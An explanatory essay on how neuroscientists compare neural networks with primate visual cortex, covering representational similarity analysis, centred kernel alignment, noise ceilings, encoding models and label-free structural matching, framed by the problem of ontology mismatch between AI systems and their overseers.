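# Do Neural Networks Share Human Concepts? Evidence from the Methods of Visual Neuroscience

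## What is an ontology mismatch, and what can visual neuroscience measure?

AI researchers use "ontology" to mean the set of concepts a person or system uses to model the world. People who oversee an AI system ask questions and set goals in their own ontology, such as whether a patient is getting better or whether money is still in an account. The system makes its predictions using internal variables learned in training, which favours variables that predict well, whether or not they match the concepts people use. An ontology mismatch occurs when the system's concepts do not map simply onto those of its overseers. This matters to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because an instruction must connect with something inside the system to have its intended effect.

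Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with brains, and they have built methods for comparing the representations of one system with those of another. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a brain or network responds to an input. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the representations of two systems agree. This differs from AI alignment, because a network could have very human-like representations and still behave in ways nobody wants.

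### The diamond example

The usual illustration of a mismatch comes from *ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong. In it, programmers want a machine to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to state because diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers understand atoms but not nuclear physics, and the machine's model of the world starts out with the same limits. The model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal then becomes to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

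Then the machine gathers evidence about nuclei and electrons. If it rebuilds its model in those terms, the model no longer contains any type-6 objects, so the count is zero for every plan, including those that produce diamond. If the programmers have instead restricted the machine to atomic models, the simplest explanation of the new evidence is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then pursue diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer.

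A human chemist in the same position would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. The article calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem, with no candidate formula. The step also requires a judgment that physics does not settle. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so whoever rebinds the goal has to decide whether it counts.

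A real mismatch would probably not come from new physics, as it does in the example. According to the LessWrong article, the trouble would likely start much earlier, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also think the deep-physics case is unlikely in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to reveal what it has inferred about events off camera. They describe instead a system that makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology, without any reference to what individual people believe. They worry most about messier internal computations that a person would not recognise as abstractions of any kind, which large language models may already contain.

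Ontology mismatch comes in degrees. In a mild case from the same report, a person tracks a diamond with a single variable whose values are places, such as "inside the vault" or "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every (x, y, z) position, recording what is there. The translation is still short, because it only has to find the diamond's position and look up which place that position belongs to. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the opposite extreme, where a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit in the system. The system then can't reliably follow instructions, because nothing inside it robustly represents what the words mean. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself has low-dimensional summaries that most learners come to use as concepts. If it is true, such extreme cases should be rare.

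*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the translation from a model's features to a human evaluator's as a linear map, so that each human feature is a weighted sum of model features. A feature is one direction of variation within a representation, such as "has fur". The paper cites a good deal of earlier evidence that large models represent human concepts linearly, and adds that only a capable model could support an exact translation. Even a good translation could leave out some of the model's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) distinguishes concepts only humans have from concepts only machines have, and proposes coining new words for the concepts they don't share.

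### One image, three recordings

The diamond machine is hypothetical, and finding out how far the concepts of actual networks differ from ours takes measurement. Researchers have done this most in vision, because they can show the same photograph to a person in a scanner, a monkey with electrodes in its brain and an artificial network, then compare all three responses. Monkeys are reasonable stand-ins for people in these experiments. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that humans and macaques both recognise objects accurately when an image appears for less than a tenth of a second.

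Researchers can now compare how humans and monkeys respond to the same photographs. The Natural Scenes Dataset holds brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For the *Triple-N Dataset*, researchers showed 1,000 of those photographs to five macaques and recorded more than 30,000 responsive units, mostly single neurons, in the late visual areas. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision models and language models predict visual responses in both species. Monkeys have no language, so if a language model predicts monkey cortex well, that cannot be because words shaped the cortex.

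This much control limits experiments to a narrow range of concepts. Photographs cover "dog" or "furry" well but hardly cover "consent", which limits what we can conclude about overseeing an AI system from any result in vision.

A vision network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit takes the outputs *x* of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the total through a nonlinear function φ:

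y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result *y* is the unit's activation for that image, and the list of activations across a layer is the layer's representation of the image. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives the desired output, such as the right label. In the Stanford lecture *The biological inspiration of CNNs*, Yamins (2025) traces the design of convolutional networks, in which each early unit covers only a small patch of the image, to ideas about how visual neurons work. These networks therefore resemble brains partly because their design drew on those ideas.

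The ventral stream is the pathway in the primate brain most tied to recognising objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular orientations. According to the physiology summarised in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes. Each neuron responds to a limited region of the visual field, called its receptive field, and receptive fields get larger along the pathway. The population of neurons in IT cortex distinguishes one object from another while tolerating changes of position, size, pose and background, so IT cortex is the natural place to look for something like a concept.

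The stages of the pathway and the layers of a network fall into the same order. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) added recordings of 8,794 units in V1, V2 and V4 of two macaques. Early layers of a convolutional network best predicted responses in V1 and V2, middle layers those in V4, and late layers those in IT cortex. One might expect this order in any two systems that build up from small patches to whole scenes. It leaves open whether the late stages contain the same concepts.

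### Spikes and blood flow

Implanted electrodes detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* describes a typical procedure. Researchers recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two awake monkeys, with each site picking up spikes from several nearby neurons. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They repeated this 25 to 50 times per image and averaged the counts. The result is a grid of numbers with a row for each image and a column for each recording site. A network layer produces a grid of the same form, with a column for each unit, which makes it possible to compare the two.

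Papale, Wang and colleagues, in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, used electrodes to record responses in V1, V4 and IT cortex to more than 25,000 photographs. But electrodes require surgery and record only from where they are implanted, so most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).

A scanner measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. It covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but not in fine detail. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that each measurement in the Natural Scenes Dataset covers a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres on a side, called a voxel, and that the scanner takes one reading every 1.6 seconds. A voxel of that size holds a great many neurons, so a single number can combine the responses of two groups of neurons with quite different preferences.

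Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, linked the two kinds of recording. They showed 700 photographs from the human data set to five macaques and correlated each electrode's responses to the images with the responses at each point of human cortex. A region in the middle of the macaque face-recognition system matched the human fusiform face area best, and a region further forward matched a human face area near the front of the temporal lobe. However, correlations extended well beyond the visual areas, and even units in macaque V1 markedly resembled human face areas. The conclusion therefore rests on which regions matched better than others, since a match alone would have shown little.

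### The noise ceiling

A neuron or voxel responds differently each time the subject sees the same photograph. Some of this variation is measurement error, and some comes from changes in the subject's state, such as wandering attention. A model given only the image cannot predict this variation, so even a perfect model cannot get a perfect score. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the data. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes it as the performance of the "true" model behind the responses.

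Repeated trials make it possible to estimate the ceiling. Differences between responses to one image across repeats give the noise variance, and what remains of the total variance is signal, the part that depends on which image was on the screen. Averaging over *n* repeats leaves the signal alone and divides the noise variance by *n*. The best possible model therefore explains this share of the variance in the averaged responses:

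ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)

This is equivalent to the formula in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*.

If 20% of a voxel's variance on single trials is signal and 80% is noise, a model can explain at most 20% of the variance when each image is shown once. Averaging over three showings, as in the Natural Scenes Dataset, raises this ceiling to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/3), or about 43%. With 12 showings, the number each test image received in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the ceiling is 75%. A network that explains 30% of the variance in the three-trial averages has therefore explained about 70% of what any model could.

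Studies often report only the corrected figure. The correction assumes that signal and noise are separate and that the noise is unrelated to the image. It also magnifies errors where the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 5%, for example, a raw score of 3% becomes 60%. Vinken and colleagues excluded points of cortex whose ceiling was below 0.2 on their scale. A model that reaches the ceiling has accounted for the repeatable responses to the test images, but its accuracy on other images is unknown.

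### Three senses of "same concept"

Even if a network scores well against the ceiling, whether it shares a concept with the brain depends on what "same concept" means, and the phrase has at least three senses in this field.

Two systems may carry *the same information*, meaning that an observer could use the state of either one to work out whatever the other distinguishes. This condition is weak on its own. The pixels of a photograph contain everything a viewer could learn from it, including whether it shows a dog, but nobody would say the pixels have the concept of a dog. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a simple readout, such as a weighted sum, can extract the information.

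Two systems may share a *similarity structure*, meaning that images which evoke similar responses in one also evoke similar responses in the other. Comparing pixels does not capture this kind of similarity, because shifting a dog half a frame to the left changes most of the pixels even though the image still shows the same dog. Two systems can also share a similarity structure while representing different properties. If the large objects in a test set are all dark, a system that registers size and a system that registers darkness will produce matching similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity methods do not establish whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

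Or two systems may rely on *the same variables in use*, meaning that the same property of the input drives what each of them does. The diamond machine's programmers needed this kind of match because they wanted the amount of diamond to guide the machine's actions. An expert's ability to calculate that amount from the machine's model would not have helped them.

An invented example shows how one sense of "ontology mismatch" can apply without another. Two machines sort boxes by their front faces. Machine A stores the base-2 logarithms of the width and the height. Machine B stores the sum of those two numbers, which is the logarithm of the area, and the height's logarithm minus the width's, which measures elongation.

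| Box (width × height) | A stores | B stores | A accepts if width is under 5 | B accepts if area is under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 × 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | yes | yes |
| 8 × 8 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 | no | no |
| 2 × 16 | 1, 4 | 5, 3 | yes | no |

The two machines hold the same information, because each one's numbers can be computed from the other's by addition and subtraction. Their similarity structure is also the same, because the distance between any two boxes in B is the distance in A times the square root of two. The machines also make the same decisions on the first three boxes. But A relies on width and B on area, and this difference appears only when someone stretches the first box from a height of 8 to 16.

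The field's main methods differ in which of these senses they can test. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates how differently each system responds to every pair of inputs, then correlates the two systems' tables. For an encoding model, researchers fit a function, usually linear, that predicts brain responses from a network's activations, and test it on images they left out of the fitting. Studies of human judgement compare a network with what people report, for example in the odd-one-out task, where a person picks which of three objects is least like the others. In an intervention, researchers change one thing in the image or inside the network and record whether the output changes. RSA and a linear fit would both give perfect scores for the two box machines, and odd-one-out choices based on the stored distances would always agree, so only an intervention could tell the machines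 apart.

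## How does representational similarity analysis compare a network with a brain?

The response grids of a cortex and a network layer both have one row for each image, but their columns can't be matched because nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron or voxel. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing how each system relates the images to one another, without matching the columns.

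### From responses to a score

The basic version of the method has four steps.

1. Show both systems the same *n* images and record each system's pattern of responses to each image.
2. Within each system, correlate the patterns for every pair of images *i* and *j*, across all its neurons, voxels or units, and subtract the result from one: d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ). The distance is 0 if the two patterns rise and fall together, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exact opposites. A table of these distances for all pairs is the system's dissimilarity matrix.
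3. Keep only the upper triangle of each matrix, which holds n(n − 1)/2 numbers. The lower triangle repeats them, and the diagonal contains only zeros, which would match in any two systems and inflate the score.
4. Correlate the two lists of numbers, usually by rank.

Spearman's correlation compares the ranks of the distances, so it requires only that the two systems put the pairs in a similar order. This is sensible because distances between patterns of blood flow need not be proportional to distances between patterns of unit activations.

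Each distance compares two patterns from the same system, so there is no need to match neurons with units. The two matrices can be compared because their rows and columns represent the same images. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, argue that a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even within one species, because individuals have different numbers of neurons. A matrix can also be built from behaviour. The MRC CBU, a brain-sciences unit in Cambridge, lists people's similarity judgements, their confusions between objects and their reaction times as possible sources.

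The drawback is that the matrix doesn't show which units carry which information. Shuffling all the units in a layer would leave every distance unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a brain and a network each respond to four photographs: a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. The photographs form six pairs. The last column is for a crude system that can only distinguish fur from metal. Ranks are in brackets.

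| Pair | Brain | Network | Crude system |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 (1) | 0.30 (2) | 0.10 (1.5) |
| dog–car | 0.90 (5) | 0.70 (3) | 0.90 (4.5) |
| dog–truck | 0.80 (3) | 0.80 (4) | 0.90 (4.5) |
| cat–car | 0.85 (4) | 0.90 (6) | 0.90 (4.5) |
| cat–truck | 0.95 (6) | 0.85 (5) | 0.90 (4.5) |
| car–truck | 0.30 (2) | 0.10 (1) | 0.10 (1.5) |

The brain's and network's ranks differ by 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 12. With six pairs, Spearman's formula gives

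ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66

Pairs with tied distances in the crude system share an average rank. The ordinary correlation between its ranks and the brain's is about 0.83, higher than the other system's.

The crude system scores higher because the network's finer distinctions don't match the brain's. Among the four pairs that cross from animals to vehicles, the rank correlation between brain and network is exactly zero. The network also represents the car and truck as more similar than the dog and cat, while the brain does the reverse. All of the network's score therefore comes from the coarse split between animals and vehicles, which the crude system also makes, and the network's finer distinctions lower its score.

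The crude system also scores higher than the network with other statistics. Correlating the raw distances instead of the ranks gives 0.92 for the network and 0.98 for the crude system. A variant of Spearman's correlation that removes the advantage of ties, by averaging over every way of breaking them, gives 0.66 and 0.69. A real study has many more pairs, but if its images fall into a few very distinct groups, those groups can dominate the score in the same way.

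### Monkeys, people and the first networks

Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared humans and monkeys using 92 images of isolated objects, including faces, body parts, and natural and artificial things. The monkey data came from 674 IT neurons in two animals. Four people saw the same images in a scanner, and the researchers used the 316 IT voxels in each person that had responded most strongly to objects in separate runs. The human and monkey matrices, each covering 4,186 pairs of images, correlated at 0.49. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate images formed separate clusters, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies within the animate one.

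That could be the dog-and-truck effect again, so the researchers repeated the comparison within the categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate images, 0.20 among inanimate ones and 0.19 for pairs that crossed the boundary. All three were well above the correlations they got by shuffling the image labels, so the species share some finer structure too. They found no significant agreement within the 12 human faces, where the correlation was −0.05. Twelve faces give only 66 pairs, which makes the test weak, but each species may also represent the faces of its own kind differently. The species agreed least on an eggplant and the back of a head, the only two images that the human participants had described as ambiguous.

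Human early visual cortex has almost none of the category structure found in IT cortex. In IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate object were more dissimilar than other pairs by 36 percentile points, compared with at most 7 in early visual cortex. Even so, the dissimilarity matrices of the two regions correlated at 0.38. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attribute this to visual similarity, probably of shape, that carries over from the early stage to the late one. Shared noise may also have contributed, since both regions were scanned at the same time. Two stages of the same pathway that organise objects quite differently can therefore correlate nearly as strongly as the same stage in two species, for which the correlation was 0.49.

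*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared the matrices of 37 computer models with those of human and monkey IT cortex. The models came from neuroscience and computer vision, and included a deep convolutional network. None had trained on the test images. Models that were better at categorising objects resembled IT more closely, in that their responses clustered more strongly by category. Models trained on labelled images might explain IT, while unsupervised ones did not. Training on labels rewards a network for separating categories, which is also how the crude system reached 0.83.

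Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separated what a network learns from what researchers do to it afterwards. Earlier studies had often mixed the two. They compared trained and untrained versions of nine image-recognition networks of 8 to 201 layers with the IT cortex of 24 people who had seen 62 images of faces, objects and places.

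They also fitted the networks to the brain data. For each layer, they found the 100 directions along which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most, and built one dissimilarity matrix per direction. They then looked for the weighted sum of these matrices that came closest to the human matrix, and combined the layers in the same way. They scored the result only on people and images left out of the fitting.

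| State of the networks | Share of explainable variance, average of nine |
|---|---|
| Untrained, not fitted | about 12% |
| Trained, not fitted | about 19% |
| Untrained, fitted | about 21% |
| Trained and fitted | about 48% |

After both steps, three of the nine networks predicted a new person's matrix about as well as other people's matrices did, and the networks differed from one another no more than the people did. A network's depth made no clear difference. Storrs and colleagues suggest that a trained network may have "the right features in the wrong proportions". Training on object labels seems to produce features that IT cortex also has, but with different relative strengths.

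The 48% is corrected for noise. Individual people's matrices are so noisy that a model could explain at most about 16% of their variance, so the fitted networks explained about 8% of the measured variance. The same nine networks could also match V1 when refitted to it, even though the matrices of V1 and IT cortex barely resemble each other (a correlation of 0.16 between one region in one person and the other region's average). So a good fitted score means that researchers can build the brain's similarity structure from the network's features, but the network itself may not treat the objects as similar in that way.

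### Why strong features dominate

Proportions matter this much because of how distances add up. If *k* counts the features of a system, the squared straight-line distance between its responses to two images is

d²(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

A feature that varies three times as much as another contributes nine times as much to the typical distance. One minus the correlation rescales each image's whole pattern but does not weight the features equally, so those that vary most still largely determine the result.

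Machine-learning researchers often use a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has the same property. It starts from similarities instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's average, one multiplies the responses to images *i* and *j* unit by unit and adds up the products to get a similarity K(i, j). Doing the same for the brain gives L(i, j), and then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

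where the sums run over all *i* and *j*. CKA is close kin to RSA, since d²(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j), and anyone who has either table can compute the other. The two methods even give the same number if the RSA uses squared straight-line distances and compares them with a cosine that allows for the errors shared by pairs with an image in common, provided the noise is independent and equally strong for every image.

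Suppose a network has eleven uncorrelated features. One separates animals from vehicles and has a variance of 9, and the other ten draw finer distinctions and have a variance of 1 each. The animal–vehicle feature then accounts for just under half (9/19) of the total variance. If a second system has only the animal–vehicle feature, the CKA between the two is 9/√(9² + 10), or about 0.94, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the second system lacks ten of the network's eleven features.

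A feature's variance is also a poor guide to its importance, because a later layer can multiply a low-variance feature by a large weight and base the whole output on it. RSA and CKA describe one layer's activations but don't measure how the next layer uses them. Measures that weight features differently can also rank the same networks in a different order.

### Mimic and modulation effects

A more serious problem than missing detail is that two systems can get a high score while responding to different properties, as with the large, dark objects mentioned earlier. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. They imagine one system that registers only how shiny an object is and another that registers only its overall shape. A balloon and a light bulb are alike in both respects,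 and a dog and a light bulb differ in both, so the two systems would represent the same pair as similar and the same pair as different.

In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the choice of images. The first of their four studies shows both effects with points on a plane. Similarity in one system depends on the straight-line distance between two points, and in the other on the angle between them, measured from the origin. If the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two systems produce highly correlated matrices. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still far apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low.

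The other three studies use real networks, and two of them use real brains. In the second study, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network normally on photographs from ten categories. They trained other networks on copies of the same photographs in which the position of one altered pixel gave away the category. These networks learned to rely completely on the pixel, classifying almost perfectly with it and close to chance without it. In one version, a search algorithm chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the normal network's distances between categories. The pixel network's similarity score with the normal network was then almost as high as a second normal network's would be. When the positions followed no such pattern, the score was much lower, even though the networks relied on the same kind of cue.

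The third study replaced the normal network with recordings from macaque IT cortex and the single pixel with a small white patch. The recordings covered 3,200 images in eight categories. Networks that relied on the patch alone matched the monkeys' cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, but again only if the distances between patch positions followed the distances between the cortex's responses.

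An obvious objection is that natural confounds are not arranged to match data from a monkey's brain. The fourth study addressed this by returning to the human IT data for the 92 images and placing the pixels by hand, using only the category tree. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. This arrangement was enough to equal the score of a normally trained network, while random positions did significantly worse. Any property that follows the same tree might have the same effect. For example, dogs look more like cats than like aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape.

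It is hard to judge how much this undermines the founding results. The networks needed the planted pixel in the test images to score highly, but the monkeys and people had seen the photographs only without it. The experiments prove that a high score can come from an irrelevant cue, and make it plausible that some published scores do. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify such a cue in any existing image set.

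### What a balanced set of images can repair

Researchers can remove a confound they have identified by changing the stimuli. In the worked example, all the animals are furry and all the vehicles are metal, so a system that sorts by material and a system that sorts by kind of object have identical matrices. Researchers could replace the cat with a metal statue of a dog and the truck with a car covered in fur. The system that sorts by material would then place the dog next to the furry car, while the system that sorts by kind would place it next to the statue. With distances of 0.1 and 0.9 as before, the correlation between the two matrices falls from 1 to −0.5, and researchers can test which one a brain's matrix resembles more.

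The design has to separate the pairwise distances, which requires more than following the usual advice to avoid a feature that predicts the category. It also works only for properties that researchers have thought of. For example, crossing material with kind of object would not remove the confound created by a telltale pixel whose position still depended on the kind of object. Natural photographs vary in an enormous number of ways at once, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes every such confound. A later conference paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, concludes that researchers will have to manipulate the images themselves, guided by theory.

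RSA supports stronger conclusions when one of the two matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis, for example that a region responds to brightness. The researcher then knows what gave that matrix its structure and can build other matrices for rival explanations. When RSA compares a brain with a large network, nobody knows what gave either matrix its structure.

### Newman's objection

The mimic effect reflects an older philosophical problem. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In logic, a relation is any list of pairs, so given enough things, one can always define a relation among them with any structure one likes. Claiming only that *some* relation with that structure exists therefore adds hardly anything beyond how many things there are.

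The objection seems to apply to RSA too. If a network and a brain each have 92 states, then for any relation among the brain's states, someone can define a relation among the network's states that mirrors it. If so, a structural match would be no evidence that the two represent the same things.

The usual reply is that RSA compares specific relations. Researchers choose the distance formula before they look at the data, and the photographs determine which brain state goes with which network state. A match can therefore fail, and often does. The networks with randomly placed pixels, for example, scored badly. I think this reply answers the claim that a match is trivial.

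Representational similarity analysis does not show what the matching states represent. Each state corresponds to a photograph, and every photograph has many properties at once, so the shininess system and the shape system both pass this test.

Whether that matters depends on one's view of representation, and Dujmović and colleagues contrast two views from philosophy. For an externalist, what a state represents depends on its relation to things in the world, so the two systems represent different things. For a holist, it depends on the state's relations to other states in the same system, so a shared geometry is a shared representation. The modulation effect is still a problem for the holist, since two systems that share a geometry on one set of images may not share it on another. People who oversee an AI system have a practical reason to side with the externalist because, like the diamond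 machine's programmers, they need a variable that tracks the right thing in the world.

### Matching objects without labels

Newman's objection also suggests an experiment. RSA assumes that the network's representation of a dog corresponds to the human's. One can drop that assumption and test how far the similarity structure alone identifies the objects.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, did this in work that appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, takes two dissimilarity matrices D and D′ without any object names and looks for the assignment that makes them agree best. It minimises

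Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Here Γ(i, k) is the share of weight that human object *i* sends to network object *k*, and every object sends and receives the same total. If *i* goes to *k* and *j* goes to *l*, the distance between *i* and *j* ought to equal the distance between *k* and *l*. The researchers then bring the names back and count how many objects sent most weight to their own counterpart. That percentage is the matching rate.

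The four photographs show how much harder this is. If each object in the brain is matched to exactly one in the network, the correct matching leaves a total squared difference of 0.1025 over the six pairs. Matching the dog to the car, the cat to the truck, the car to the cat and the truck to the dog leaves only 0.0425, and no other matching leaves less. The matching with the smallest difference therefore gets every object wrong, even though the network has an RSA score of 0.66. The crude system does no better than guessing, because eight matchings fit it equally well and, on average, only a quarter of them match any given object correctly.

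Takahashi and colleagues compared networks with people's judgements rather than their brain activity. They used distances between 1,854 objects, derived from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. They tested 24 trained networks, along with untrained ones. Supervised networks had learned from labelled images, self-supervised networks from images alone, and CLIP networks from images paired with text.

| Training | Typical RSA correlation | Objects matched without names |
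|---|---|---|
| Images alone (contrastive) | about 0.4 | chance level |
| Labelled images | about 0.4 | about 10% for some, chance level for most |
| Images paired with text (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% for the best few |

Random guessing would match about one object in 1,854. The CLIP network that the researchers single out as a success matched 26.2%, and many of its errors landed on objects with a related meaning. RSA had scored self-supervised and supervised networks similarly, but the self-supervised networks did worse on this stricter test. Their responses still formed clusters that agreed with human categories such as animals, food and vehicles about as well as the supervised networks' clusters did. They had the coarse structure but lacked the fine detail, a difference that RSA has trouble detecting.

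The search for the best assignment is difficult and can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also reported the highest matching rate among the 500 solutions they found for each network. By this measure, most networks trained with labels or text reached around 10% or more, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.46%. Picking the solution with the highest rate requires the object names, so this measure no longer tests structure alone, but the gap between the groups remains.

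The method requires a more detailed match than RSA does but, like RSA, it does not test whether the two systems represent the same properties. If shininess and shape gave exactly the same distances between all 1,854 objects, a system that registered only shininess would match one that registered only shape as well as it matched a copy of itself.

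## What follows when a network predicts brain activity?

Representational similarity analysis keeps a network's features in their original proportions. An encoding model predicts the brain's responses from the network's activations, and researchers can reweight the features when they fit it. When neuroscientists report that a network "predicts" visual cortex, they usually mean that an encoding model successfully predicted responses to images not used to fit it.

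### Fitting the map

Let X be the network's response grid and Y the brain's. Researchers set some of the images aside and use the rest to look for a table of weights β that brings the weighted sums Xβ close to Y. Each voxel gets its own weight for every unit in the layer.

A layer can have 100,000 units, while most experiments use a few thousand images at most. When weights outnumber images, countless choices of β reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, and many of them predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights. It picks

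β̂ = the β that minimises ‖Xβ − Y‖² + α‖β‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors on the training images, the second adds up the squared weights, and α sets how much the second term counts.

When the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each feature's ordinary regression weight by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the sum of the feature's squared values over the training images. The earlier network had eleven features, one with a variance of 9 and ten with a variance of 1. Over 100 training images, λ is about 900 for the strong feature and 100 for each weak one. If the penalty α is 100, the strong feature keeps 90% of its weight and the weak ones keep 50%. With a tiny penalty, all the features keep nearly all their weight. As the penalty grows, the weak features lose a larger share of theirs, so the predictions depend more on the strong one.

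The researchers then predict the responses to the images they set aside and compute the share of variance explained, 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is a measured response, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average response. They divide this share by the noise ceiling to get the score. Kazemian (2025) describes a quick way to estimate the ceiling in the Stanford lecture *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, by correlating one half of the repeated trials with the other. If the halves correlate at r, a standard correction puts the ceiling for the average of all trials at 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.6 gives a ceiling of 75%, so a model that explains 45% of the variance scores 60%.

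Regression and similarity measures can disagree about the same pair of systems. Suppose a patch of cortex has just one feature, and it is one of the network's ten weak ones. The centred kernel alignment between the two is 1/√91, or about 0.10, which suggests almost no match. A regression with a small penalty would predict the patch perfectly, because it can give that feature a large weight and the others none. Which measure is better depends on the question. The regression shows that the network contains the feature, and the low alignment reflects how weak the feature is there.

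Researchers can learn little from either number about the network's other ten features. To find out whether those features have counterparts in the brain, they have to reverse the regression and predict the network's units from brain activity.

### How free should the map be?

A linear map is a compromise between stricter and looser options. The strict option is to pair each neuron with the single unit that correlates with it best. Kazemian considers this workable for the retina, where the parts correspond from one animal to the next, but not for IT cortex, where two animals don't have exactly the same units. The loose option is to train a second deep network to predict the brain data from the first one's activations. This often improves prediction, but the second network may then account for most of the accuracy. Given enough data, it could even predict the brain data directly from pixels,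 which would make the first network irrelevant.

Researchers usually defend the linear map by arguing that a downstream neuron could compute roughly the same kind of weighted sum from its inputs, so the map recovers only information that is already easy to extract from the representation. This defence is reasonable, but a regression can weight 100,000 units at once, and no neuron is known to combine a layer's outputs that way.

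The lecture also describes a proposal by Thobani and colleagues (2025) to use data to decide which maps to allow. They first look for the narrowest class of maps that can predict one animal's responses from another's in the same brain area. The class must also keep different areas distinct, since a map flexible enough to turn any area into any other would be useless. They then treat the network as another animal and compare it using only maps from that class. The lecture applies this method to recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, using 118 visual stimuli. This seems better than choosing maps by habit. It tests whether a network is as similar to an animal's brain as another animal's brain is, although two brains of the same species share a good deal of anatomy that no network has.

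### From hand-labelled scenes to trained networks

Before 2014, models of high-level human vision relied on people to label the objects and actions in images. *Pixels to Voxels* (Agrawal, Stansbury and colleagues, 2014) instead predicted activity in people's high-level visual areas directly from pixels, using two classes of model from computer vision and machine learning. Both classes predicted the activity accurately, which was an early sign that good prediction might not single out one kind of model.

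The best-known study of that year is *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques viewing 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories, set against unrelated backgrounds. They also generated thousands of convolutional networks with different architectures, and measured how well each one categorised objects and how well a linear map from its activations predicted responses at the IT sites. Networks that categorised better tended to predict these responses better. The group then built a network optimised only for categorisation. Its top layer explained just under half of the explainable variance in IT cortex, much more than earlier models did, and a middle layer best predicted responses in V4.

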